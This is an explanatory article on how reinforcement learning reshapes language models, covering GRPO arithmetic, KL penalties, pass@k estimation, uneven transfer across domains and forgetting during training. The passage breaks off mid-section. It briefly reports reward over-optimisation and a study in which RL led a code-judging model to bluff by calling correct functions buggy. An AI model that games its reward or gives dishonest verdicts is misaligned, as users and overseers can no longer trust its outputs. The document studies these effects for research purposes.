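# What reinforcement learning costs a language model: uneven gains, over-optimised rewards and the alternatives

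## How reinforcement learning changes a language model, and how its effects are measured

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its attempts and making the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it after the main phase of training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. RL accounts for much of these models' recent progress in mathematics and programming. However, a model may improve sharply on the kind of problem it practised, stay the same on others, and lose some abilities it had before.

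RL used to be a finishing touch and is now where much of the money goes. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, showed an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their computing power. Between early 2024 and the end of 2026 the share for RL and other late-stage training rises from 5% to 55%, and the share for the main text-reading phase falls from 67% to 7%. (The later quarters are projections.)

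### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this phase, called pre-training, a neural network receives the start of a passage and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The resulting model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

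Some pre-trained models already behave much more like assistants than others. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several pre-trained models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding instructions. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the least likely to answer rather than ramble on. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time, and the researchers suspect that their pre-training text already contained questions joined to answers. This possibility matters because a large share of open RL experiments start from Qwen models.

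The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues the same predictive training on fixed example answers that the model learns to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by hired labellers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons between the model's own answers, which SFT lacks. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked alternative answers to some 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. The language model then wrote its own answers to 31,000 prompts, and training pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

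Some tasks need no human opinion because a program can check the result. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the version that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs tests on code, and the reward is usually 1 or 0. In the Tülu recipe, RLVR was a small last stage on roughly 10,000 prompts, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek made RLVR the main part of R1's training recipe, and R1-Zero, an earlier trial model, went straight from pre-training to RL without SFT. By 2026 several developers were using extensive RL to train a separate specialist model for each domain, then training one final model to reproduce all the specialists' skills. The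 leading laboratories have not published their full recipes, so most controlled evidence on side effects comes from open models of modest size.

In this literature, "base model" can mean either a model fresh from pre-training or whichever model a given RL run starts from, which may already have gone through SFT. The second meaning is the useful one for judging what RL did, because every gain or loss is measured from that starting point.

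### One training step in numbers

The most common RLVR algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to predict how much reward to expect on each prompt. GRPO instead samples a group of complete answers ("rollouts") to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

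Suppose the model answers one mathematics problem eight times and gets it right three times. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that mean, so a correct answer gets +0.625 and an incorrect one −0.375. The update then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers that of every token in the incorrect ones, in proportion to these advantages. A clipping rule limits how far any probability can move at once. All tokens in an answer share its advantage, so when the final answer is correct, the update also reinforces any mistakes in the steps leading to it.

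GRPO as DeepSeek published it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, that deviation is 0.484, so the advantages become +1.29 and −0.77. The effect of this division depends on how the group splits between higher and lower rewards.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct / incorrect | The same, divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
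| 0 | – / 0 | no update |
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 3 | +0.625 / −0.375 | +1.29 / −0.77 |
| 4 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 / – | no update |

When all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward gradient. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated how often this happens. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the answers in a group of size G are all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For a group of eight, that is under 1% when p is one half and about two in three when p is 5%. Across the recorded solve rates of some 215,000 problems in the Big-Math dataset, 44% of groups of eight would contribute no reward gradient.

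Liu and colleagues object to the division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out. However, in a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, ordinary GRPO raised success on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO distorts training by averaging over the length of each answer. A long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short one, so wrong answers grow longer over training. This may account for some of the lengthening that people had interpreted as deeper reasoning.

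This step also makes the starting point important, because an answer that never appears in a group can never earn a reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an artificial task that rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that already produced the quotation 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%, while one with 1.7 billion parameters went from 0.5% to 10%. A model with 8 billion parameters that started at zero stayed there despite its larger size. When near misses earned partial credit, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached almost 50%, so the all-or-nothing reward accounted for a good part of the obstacle.

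### The penalty for drifting

Left to chase reward alone, a model can wander far from the fluent text it began with. RLHF therefore usually maximises a penalised objective:

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference is normally the model at the start of the run. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Researchers sample answers from the trained model, divide each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the reference, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the models are identical, and its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. If the trained model always gives one answer that the reference gave one time in twenty, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3 nats. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for divergence, so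 a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and leaves less room to increase reward.

This divergence increases much more when a model adopts improbable answers than when it abandons old ones. A model that used to split evenly between two solution methods and now uses only one has moved just 0.69 nats, while one that switches to an answer the reference gave once in a million has moved nearly 14. The average also covers only the prompts in the training set, so a run on mathematics problems can keep its measured divergence small while the model's answers about history change.

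In practice, β differs between the two kinds of RL. The *DeepSeekMath* run used a β of 0.04. Liu and colleagues, whose rewards came from a rule-based checker, set β to zero, which also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would use during training. They argue that a reward model is accurate only near the answers it learned from, whereas a program that checks a sum stays accurate however much the language model changes. This is a fair argument about the reward, but it doesn't address the other reason for staying close to the reference model, which is to preserve abilities that the reward never tests.

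### Counting right answers

The basic measure of success is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It gives some indication of the range of solutions a model can produce, and it is useful in practice when a checker can identify the correct answer.

Estimating pass@k by drawing k answers once and looking for a success gives a noisy result. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its Codex programming model. One draws a larger number n of answers, counts the c correct ones, and computes

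pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k answers drawn from the pool are all wrong. Evaluators then average over problems. With the earlier group of eight answers and three successes, pass@1 is 0.375, pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or 0.64, and pass@4 is 1 − 5/70, or 0.93. The tempting shortcut of plugging the observed success rate into 1 − (1−p)^k gives 0.85 for four answers, and the Codex paper shows that this shortcut is too low on average. The estimator has conditions of its own, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out: the n answers must be independent draws from the model, and n should be reasonably large relative to k. Eight answers are too few for a trustworthy pass@4.

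For a model about to undergo RL, pass@8 is the chance that a training group of eight answers contains at least one correct answer to learn from. Liu and colleagues used it to check whether models were ready for RL.

Scores before and after RL depend on the prompt format as well as the model, so claims about what RL adds depend heavily on whether the "before" score was a fair one. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any RL, on five mathematics benchmarks under different prompt formats. The format from DeepSeek's R1 work gave an average of 0.0%, Qwen's own format 26.5%, and the bare question 38.2%. An RL run that began with the R1 format and finished at 40% would appear to have created mathematical ability from nothing, but its gain over the bare-question score would be less than two points.

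### Jagged gains and three kinds of cost

A single average can also hide large differences between tasks. Researchers call a model's abilities jagged when it does well on some tasks and poorly on others that a person would think similar. The effects of training are jagged when performance rises steeply on some tasks but rises little, or falls, on seemingly similar ones. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

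The best-known demonstration is an experiment with 758 management consultants, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more and worked about a quarter faster. On a business problem chosen to be beyond its abilities, 84% of those without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those also briefed on how to prompt it.

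Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) links jaggedness to RLVR, arguing that abilities "spike" near checkable domains because training can reward only what a program can check. This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because the consultants used GPT-4 in 2023, before RLVR became a major stage of training, and in Gans's mathematical model jaggedness arises from irregular gaps in what a system knows alone. Isolating RL's own contribution requires comparing the same model before and after RL.

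Such comparisons can reveal three distinct problems. The first is a lack of transfer, where the model improves on in-domain tasks (those of the kind in its RL training data) but its scores on out-of-domain tasks stay flat. The second is forgetting, where the model does worse than its own starting point on something it could do before. The third is over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to represent stalls or declines. This can happen even on the task being trained. Before-and-after tests on other tasks distinguish forgetting from a lack of transfer, but they do not reliably detect over-optimisation, which requires a measure of quality that was not used in training.

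The term "out-of-domain" can be applied loosely. *DeepSeekMath* reported gains on every out-of-domain benchmark after RL on two English mathematics datasets, but those benchmarks also tested mathematics, either in Chinese or with software tools.

Even specialists use these terms loosely. The chapter *Regularization* in Lambert's textbook applies "over-optimization" to a model that learns too much from one reward and performs worse outside the training distribution, which is closer to forgetting. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their model worse than GPT-3 at several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a loss they called an "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary text prediction back into the RL updates removed most of this loss without lowering labellers' preference for the model's answers.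 Extra web text is unlikely to have fixed a faulty reward model, so forgetting is the more likely cause.

Clay and colleagues produced the different patterns deliberately by using random rewards, which carry no information about quality. They trained an SFT version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training on only 100 mathematics prompts cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 86% to about 32%, but lowered its scores on a general-knowledge exam and an instruction-following test by only two or three points. With 10,000 prompts from mixed domains, all three scores collapsed. But the same random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics prompts raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Clay and colleagues attribute to the model's strong existing tendency towards correct mathematical answers. A higher score after RL is therefore, by itself, weak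 evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

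## Whether gains carry over to tasks outside the training data

In 2022, InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension and translation after training on a wide range of user requests. RLVR usually uses a narrower set of problems, mostly mathematics and code. Developers hope this training also teaches general skills, such as planning a solution or checking one's own work, that would help with questions about law or medicine.

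To test whether gains carry over to other tasks, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 published RL-trained models with the models they started from. They also trained a small model on one kind of problem at a time. On average, accuracy rose on tasks like those in the training data and fell on the rest. The direction of this result is fairly robust, but its size depends heavily on a handful of models and two very large benchmarks.

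### Eighteen models before and after RL

The 18 models have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues tested each one and its starting model on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in programming and five in what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. Average pass@1 rose by 2.87 percentage points in-domain and fell by 3.19 points out-of-domain.

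The most extreme case is Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, which was trained on coding problems it generated itself. It gained 30.12 points in-domain and lost 23.31 elsewhere. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, trained only on mathematics, gained 5.4 points in-domain and 1.7 elsewhere, and DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview, trained only on code, gained 4.6 and 4.0. Only four of the 18 models gained on both kinds of task, but for 13 of the 18, the in-domain change was better than the change elsewhere.

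A few models strongly affect these averages. Without the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models, the average in-domain gain becomes a loss of 0.2 points. Out-of-domain, three models lost more than 23 points each, while the other 15 gained 1.3 points on average. Dropping only the worst results would bias the comparison against the finding, so the medians are a better guide. The median change was +1.7 points in-domain and −2.5 out-of-domain, so the typical model does show the pattern, but with a smaller gap than the averages suggest.

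### What the pooled scores can hide

Hu and colleagues combine benchmarks into one accuracy difference:

Δ = Σ N × R × (accuracy after − accuracy before) / Σ N × R

N is the number of questions in a benchmark and R is the number of times the benchmark was run. Every answer therefore has equal weight, and a large benchmark can count for more than several small ones combined. The two smallest mathematics sets were run 16 times and everything else once, so the 40 questions of AMC 2023, a school competition, contribute 640 answers and outweigh the 500 from MATH-500.

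Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B's pooled score fell by 23 points even though the model improved on six of its nine out-of-domain benchmarks. Its accuracy rose from 11.4% to 80.1% on GSM8K and from 22.8% to 76.1% on TabFact, which asks whether a table supports a statement. The pooled score fell because accuracy on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, dropped from 61.7% to 17.5%. Zyphra's ZR1-1.5B, trained on mathematics and code, also improved on four of the five knowledge benchmarks, but its out-of-domain score fell by 5.5 points because its accuracy on FinBench, a set of financial problems, dropped from 52.0% to 26.6%. LegalBench and FinBench evidently contribute most of the questions in the knowledge group.

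The second measure is a pooled odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the ratio divides the odds after RL by the odds before, so a value above 1 means improvement. The same gain in percentage points produces a larger ratio when the starting score is very low. Going from 50% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.5, while going from 5% to 15% gives about 3.4. Across the 18 models the average out-of-domain odds ratio is 1.32, which suggests improvement, although average accuracy fell. The average is above 1 only because of the 14-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model, which has a ratio of 8.5. Without that model the average is 0.90.

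Very low starting scores are also suspicious because they may reflect answers in the wrong format. Before RL, that 14-billion-parameter model scored 4.3% on TabFact, where guessing would give about 50%, and 5.0% on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, despite being a coding model. It was probably failing to give answers in the form the marking program expected, so much of the apparent gain may come from better formatting, as with the prompt formats that Liu and colleagues compared. The opposite can happen too. Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact after training on mathematics and code, which is too far below chance to be explained only by the model knowing less about tables.

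A format failure is still a failure for the user, but it is a different problem from lost knowledge and may be easier to fix. Hu and colleagues' accuracy figures do not distinguish between the two.

Comparing published models also mixes the effect of RL with the effects of everything else that changed between the two versions. The study classes Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B as a model trained on instruction following, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 2.9% to 56.2%. RL on instruction following alone is unlikely to have caused that increase.

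### One model, three training sets

To remove such differences, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one model with the same GRPO settings, each on 40,000 problems of a single kind. The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from R1. The table gives accuracy in per cent and omits two programming benchmarks on which every version scored below 4%.

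| Benchmark | Before RL | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | 68.3 | 68.8 | 66.6 | 68.8 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
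| BigCodeBench (code) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| USACO (code) | 5.2 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| TabFact (tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the pooled mathematics score by 3.1 points and lowered the pooled score on everything else by 1.8. But the mathematics model improved on most of the programming benchmarks. Its scores fell on FinBench and MedQA, as did those of the other two models, regardless of their training data. On law and tables, all three models stayed within about a point of the starting model. The harm to other domains was therefore narrow in this experiment, and FinBench and MedQA account for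 nearly all of the decline on the knowledge benchmarks.

The gains are uneven even within the training domain. The code model more than doubled its score on BigCodeBench, where programs have to call functions from many software libraries, but lost 12 points on HumanEval, which consists of short, self-contained exercises.

Hu and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to how structured each task is. Mathematics and programming follow deterministic steps in a formal notation, whereas a legal or financial question may require interpretation and judgement about incomplete evidence. They conclude that skills transfer between structured domains but not from structured domains to unstructured ones, although training on unstructured problems does help with structured ones. The claim that skills transfer between structured domains has reasonable support, although transfer from mathematics to code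 was stronger than the reverse. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the benchmark tasks and labelled each step of its reasoning by type, such as planning, setting up or checking. The mix of steps was most similar between mathematics and code (a divergence of 0.18, where zero means identical) and least similar between code and knowledge tasks (0.69).

The claimed transfer from unstructured to structured tasks is weaker. The model trained on knowledge problems gained between 0.5 and 4.4 points on all four mathematics benchmarks. However, the divergence measure is symmetric, so it can't explain why skills would transfer in only one direction. The two published models trained on finance don't fit the idea either. Fino1-8B improved on none of the mathematics benchmarks, and Fin-o1-14B scored lower on three of the four, falling from 67.5% to 22.1% on AIME.

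During the knowledge training, the model's reward rose by 71%, much more than in the other two runs, but its accuracy on the knowledge benchmarks fell. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that unstructured tasks have little in common with each other. A simpler explanation is that the training questions, which came from a general multi-subject collection, were not really "in-domain" for tests of medicine, law and finance.

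A longer run on mathematics shows how the gap develops:

| Training steps | In-domain change | Out-of-domain change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.7 | −0.3 | 2.1 |
| 600 (one pass through the data) | +4.5 | −0.9 | 5.5 |
| 1,200 (two passes) | +4.7 | −1.5 | 6.2 |

Nearly three-quarters of the widening comes from further gains in mathematics, and the rest from further losses elsewhere. This run scored about 73% on MATH-500 at every half-pass, 11 points below the starting model, although the shorter run had improved on that model. Several other later runs show a similar drop, so a change in the test set-up may be responsible. The pooled score still rose because of GSM8K and the heavily repeated competition questions.

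### Is it the small models, or the narrow data?

The 1.5-billion-parameter model was an unusual starting point because it had already learned much of its reasoning from the answers of R1, an RL-trained model. That left less for further RL to add. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the mathematics run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model that had not been trained this way. It gained 6.5 points in-domain and 1.4 out-of-domain. The gap was about as large as before (5.1 points against 4.9), but this time performance on other tasks rose overall. The choice of starting model can evidently determine whether narrow training shows up as weak transfer or as a loss on other tasks.

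In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that RLVR improved causal reasoning, especially on more complex questions, but only in models that were already competent enough before training. An experiment on weak models may therefore understate what RL could teach stronger ones.

Larger models also transfer poorly to other subjects, at least when the training data is all mathematics. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Accuracy improved steadily on mathematics benchmarks outside the training set, ranging in difficulty from GSM8K to AIME, but barely improved on programming and graduate-level science. The larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, in which the solver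 works out from a list of clues who lives in which house.

Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive training on mathematics may damage other forms of reasoning. They have less evidence for damage than for weak transfer, because the puzzle and science tests had 200 questions each, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points on a single test for a model scoring near 50%. But the weak transfer appears in models that are nearly fifty times the size of the one Hu and colleagues trained and had no prior training on R1's answers, so neither small size nor distillation can fully explain it.

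Narrow training data is a more likely reason for gains not carrying over. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined this with agents, which are models that act over many turns and receive a response after each action. It used five text environments: WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items from recipes, as in Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after GRPO training in one environment, with the trained environment in bold.

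| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

The average gain was 41 points in the trained environment and 3.4 points in the others. The 3-billion-parameter version gained 51 and 3.3 points. Most of the transfer was positive, and some was large. Training on search raised the shopping score by 18 points, because the agent learned to search for the key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Transfer was also strong between tasks in the same environment. Training on only the easier WebShop tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter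 model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

The worst loss came after training in BabyAI, when the agent's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded from the agent's behaviour that it had come to depend on this list and so struggled to choose valid actions without one. Benchmarks that require only a final answer could easily miss this kind of dependence.

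Training in additional environments helped in several cases. An agent trained only in WebShop improved by 7 points on TextCraft, which it had never seen, and agents then trained in a second environment improved by 10 to 16. But further training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score of an agent trained in TextCraft from 38.3 to 23.0. The order of training also mattered, since BabyAI followed by SearchQA gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than the reverse order.

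Hu and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model on a mix of about 13,300 problems from each of their three domains. Compared with the starting model, programming scores rose by 1.9 points, while scores fell by 2.2 on knowledge tasks and 3.6 on mathematics. Most of the mathematics loss comes from an 18-point drop on MATH-500, the benchmark with the odd later scores, so this result is poor evidence for or against mixed training.

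*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, reports a more favourable result for search agents built on a much larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, an open model with over 100 billion parameters. Databricks trained the agents with RL on two tasks: finding the one entity that satisfies several constraints, and writing biomedical reports from many sources. The agents improved on both, and also on four tasks that were not in the RL data, which involved financial reports, exhaustive lists of entities, technical documentation and internal company notes. Training on the two tasks together generalised better than training on either alone.

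Those four tasks do differ in subject and in the kind of answer required, but like the training tasks, they all have the agent query the same kind of search tool, gather evidence over several rounds and answer from what it finds. *KARL* is therefore good evidence that a search skill can carry over to new documents and questions, much as it did from SearchQA to WebShop, but it has little bearing on tasks that need no search. *KARL* matches Claude Opus 4.6 only by running ten attempts in parallel, so that headline result reflects extra computation at the time of use as well as whatever RL contributed.

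### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

All these experiments test transfer to tasks that still have a known answer or a scoring rule. The larger dispute is about work that has neither, such as choosing a research direction or running a company. If RL on checkable tasks improves that work too, developers can keep building more practice problems. Otherwise, they need a different source of training signal to make progress on it.

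In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel set out the case for doubting that gains carry over, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He says the labs are betting that training on millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving skill, and he calls whether this will work an open empirical question. He also argues that RL needs tasks that are not only checkable but can be attempted by thousands of copies of a model in parallel from an identical starting point. A code repository allows this, but a live shopping site, a court case or an election campaign does not. He uses this to explain why models have improved more slowly at operating a computer than at programming, even though it is easy to check results such as whether an order has gone through.

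This argument explains well why direct training is difficult in such areas, but it is less helpful for judging whether skills learned elsewhere will transfer to them. On transfer, Patel relies mainly on a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that RL on short tasks does not necessarily prepare a model for long tasks, though he concedes that he may be reading too much into it.

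By contrast, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also from June 2026, reports that every capability the company can measure has followed the same upward curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality. Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic employees' most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models to propose the next step. Its best model's proposal beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

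These are large improvements on tasks without a simple answer key. But the tasks come from software and AI research, which are close to the domains where RL is strongest, and another Claude model judged success in both cases. Anthropic itself reports that large gaps remain in choosing goals. A more fundamental problem is that skills can improve together without transfer between them. A developer can also train on open-ended tasks directly, with a model grading the answers, or improve pre-training, and either would improve the softer skills without transfer from mathematics and code. To separate these causes, researchers would need the developer's training mixture or a controlled run without the open-ended tasks.

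The claim about a shared curve also has a measurement problem. Lewis points out in *General capability* (2026) that AI benchmarks have no fixed unit like degrees Celsius, so a ten-point gain on one test need not represent the same improvement as ten points on another, or ten points higher up the same test. Two skills can therefore follow similar curves while improving by very different amounts. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the pooled accuracy differences that Hu and colleagues use. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and linked it to reasoning models. It is therefore hard to argue that RL-era progress has been slight, but the gains could still be very uneven across skills.

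Researchers who train these models disagree less about whether gains carry over than the public debate suggests. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, thought it unlikely that AI would excel at everything people turn into a benchmark or training environment and still fall short in the real world. He argued that generalisation from RL is already visible in practice. John Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed but emphasised that each new model catches up with people in some areas and the work then stalls on whatever it still does badly, which often includes judgement and checking its own results.

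## How training on some problems changes the answers to others

After training only on code, Hu and colleagues' small model improved on one programming benchmark and got worse on another. This can happen because a language model uses many of the same weights to produce different answers, so an update that improves one answer may make others better or worse.

### One update, two problems

A simple formula approximates the effect of a single small update. It uses the log-odds of a right answer, x, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The gradient ∇x lists, for every weight in the network, how quickly x changes as that weight increases. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the formula for questions with two possible verdicts and for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. In terms of right and wrong answers, it is

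change in x_j ≈ η × Σ_i P_i × ⟨∇x_i, ∇x_j⟩

Here j is any problem, in the training batch or not, the sum runs over the problems i in the batch, and η is the step size. P_i, the push from problem i, is the sum of the advantages of the correct answers in its group. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results.

Suppose a model has just two weights and gets problem A right three times out of eight. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.625, so the three together give a push of 1.875. Let A's gradient be (2, 1) and the step size 0.1. A's inner product with itself is 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, so its log-odds rise by 0.1 × 1.875 × 5, or about 0.94, and its success rate goes from 38% to 61%. The model answers problem B correctly 90% of the time, and the update uses no answers to B. If B's gradient is (1, 0), its inner product with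 A's is +2, and B's success rate rises to 93%. If it is (−1, 0), the inner product is −2 and the rate falls to 86%. A real training step has a much smaller effect, but a run has hundreds of steps.

Training on problem B itself pushes only weakly in the other direction. Averaged over many groups of eight answers, a problem's push is 7 × p × (1 − p), where p is its success rate. That is 1.75 at 50%, 0.33 at 95% and 0.07 at 99%, and a group with eight right answers has no push at all. Training on a problem therefore does less and less to keep it mastered, while updates from other problems continue to change its success rate. If the rate falls, more of the problem's groups will mix right and wrong answers, and training on them will push the rate back up, but only if the problem comes up again. Very high success rates are also less sensitive, and the shift that took B from 90% to 86% would lower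 a rate of 99% by less than half a percentage point.

Bottman and Oblomkov, who use the formula to calculate when RL teaches a model to bluff, also produced an extreme case of spillover. They fine-tuned a coding model with 3 billion parameters to judge whether Python functions were correct or buggy. They then ran RL on buggy functions alone, with rewards that favoured answering "buggy" and giving an input on which the function fails. The share of correct functions that the model called correct fell from 80% to 42% after ten steps, 2% after 20 and 0% after 30, entirely because of updates on buggy functions. Gradients measured before the run also indicated that an update from buggy functions would move the verdict on correct functions about as far as an update from correct functions would (a ratio of 1.08). This was a single run, but the effect is too large to put down to chance.

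Most pairs of tasks are less closely related than two verdicts on the same question. Bottman and Oblomkov cite measurements in which RL updates for different tasks were nearly orthogonal (their inner product was close to zero). That would fit Hu and colleagues' runs, in which scores on law and tables barely changed.

For long solutions, where a problem has many possible right answers, the same relation holds between individual answers. Training on one answer changes another's log-probability by roughly the step size, times the trained answer's advantage, times the inner product of the two answers' gradients. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) tracked such changes in Qwen2.5-Math and Llama-3.2-3B models during RL on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose, but the models became less likely to produce correct solutions that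 they had written before RL. Some of this decline is harmless, because a model that abandons one correct solution may prefer another. The effect of each update on answers outside its batch also grew during training.

### Problems won and lost during one run

Finding out whether models lose whole problems requires following individual problems through training. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a problem mastered when every answer in its group is right. Retention is the share of problems mastered at one step that are still mastered at a later step, and regression is the share that are not. If a model has mastered 200 problems at step 100 and still masters 170 of them at step 150, retention is 85% and regression 15%, however many new problems it has mastered in between. They call the simultaneous gain and loss of mastered problems correct-set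 turnover.

Their main model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which takes both images and text. They trained it with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on problems that a smaller model had failed in all four attempts. Validation accuracy levelled off after roughly 100 steps, but the model kept failing more of the validation problems it had once solved. By step 450, it was failing about 190 of the roughly 500 it had solved at some point.

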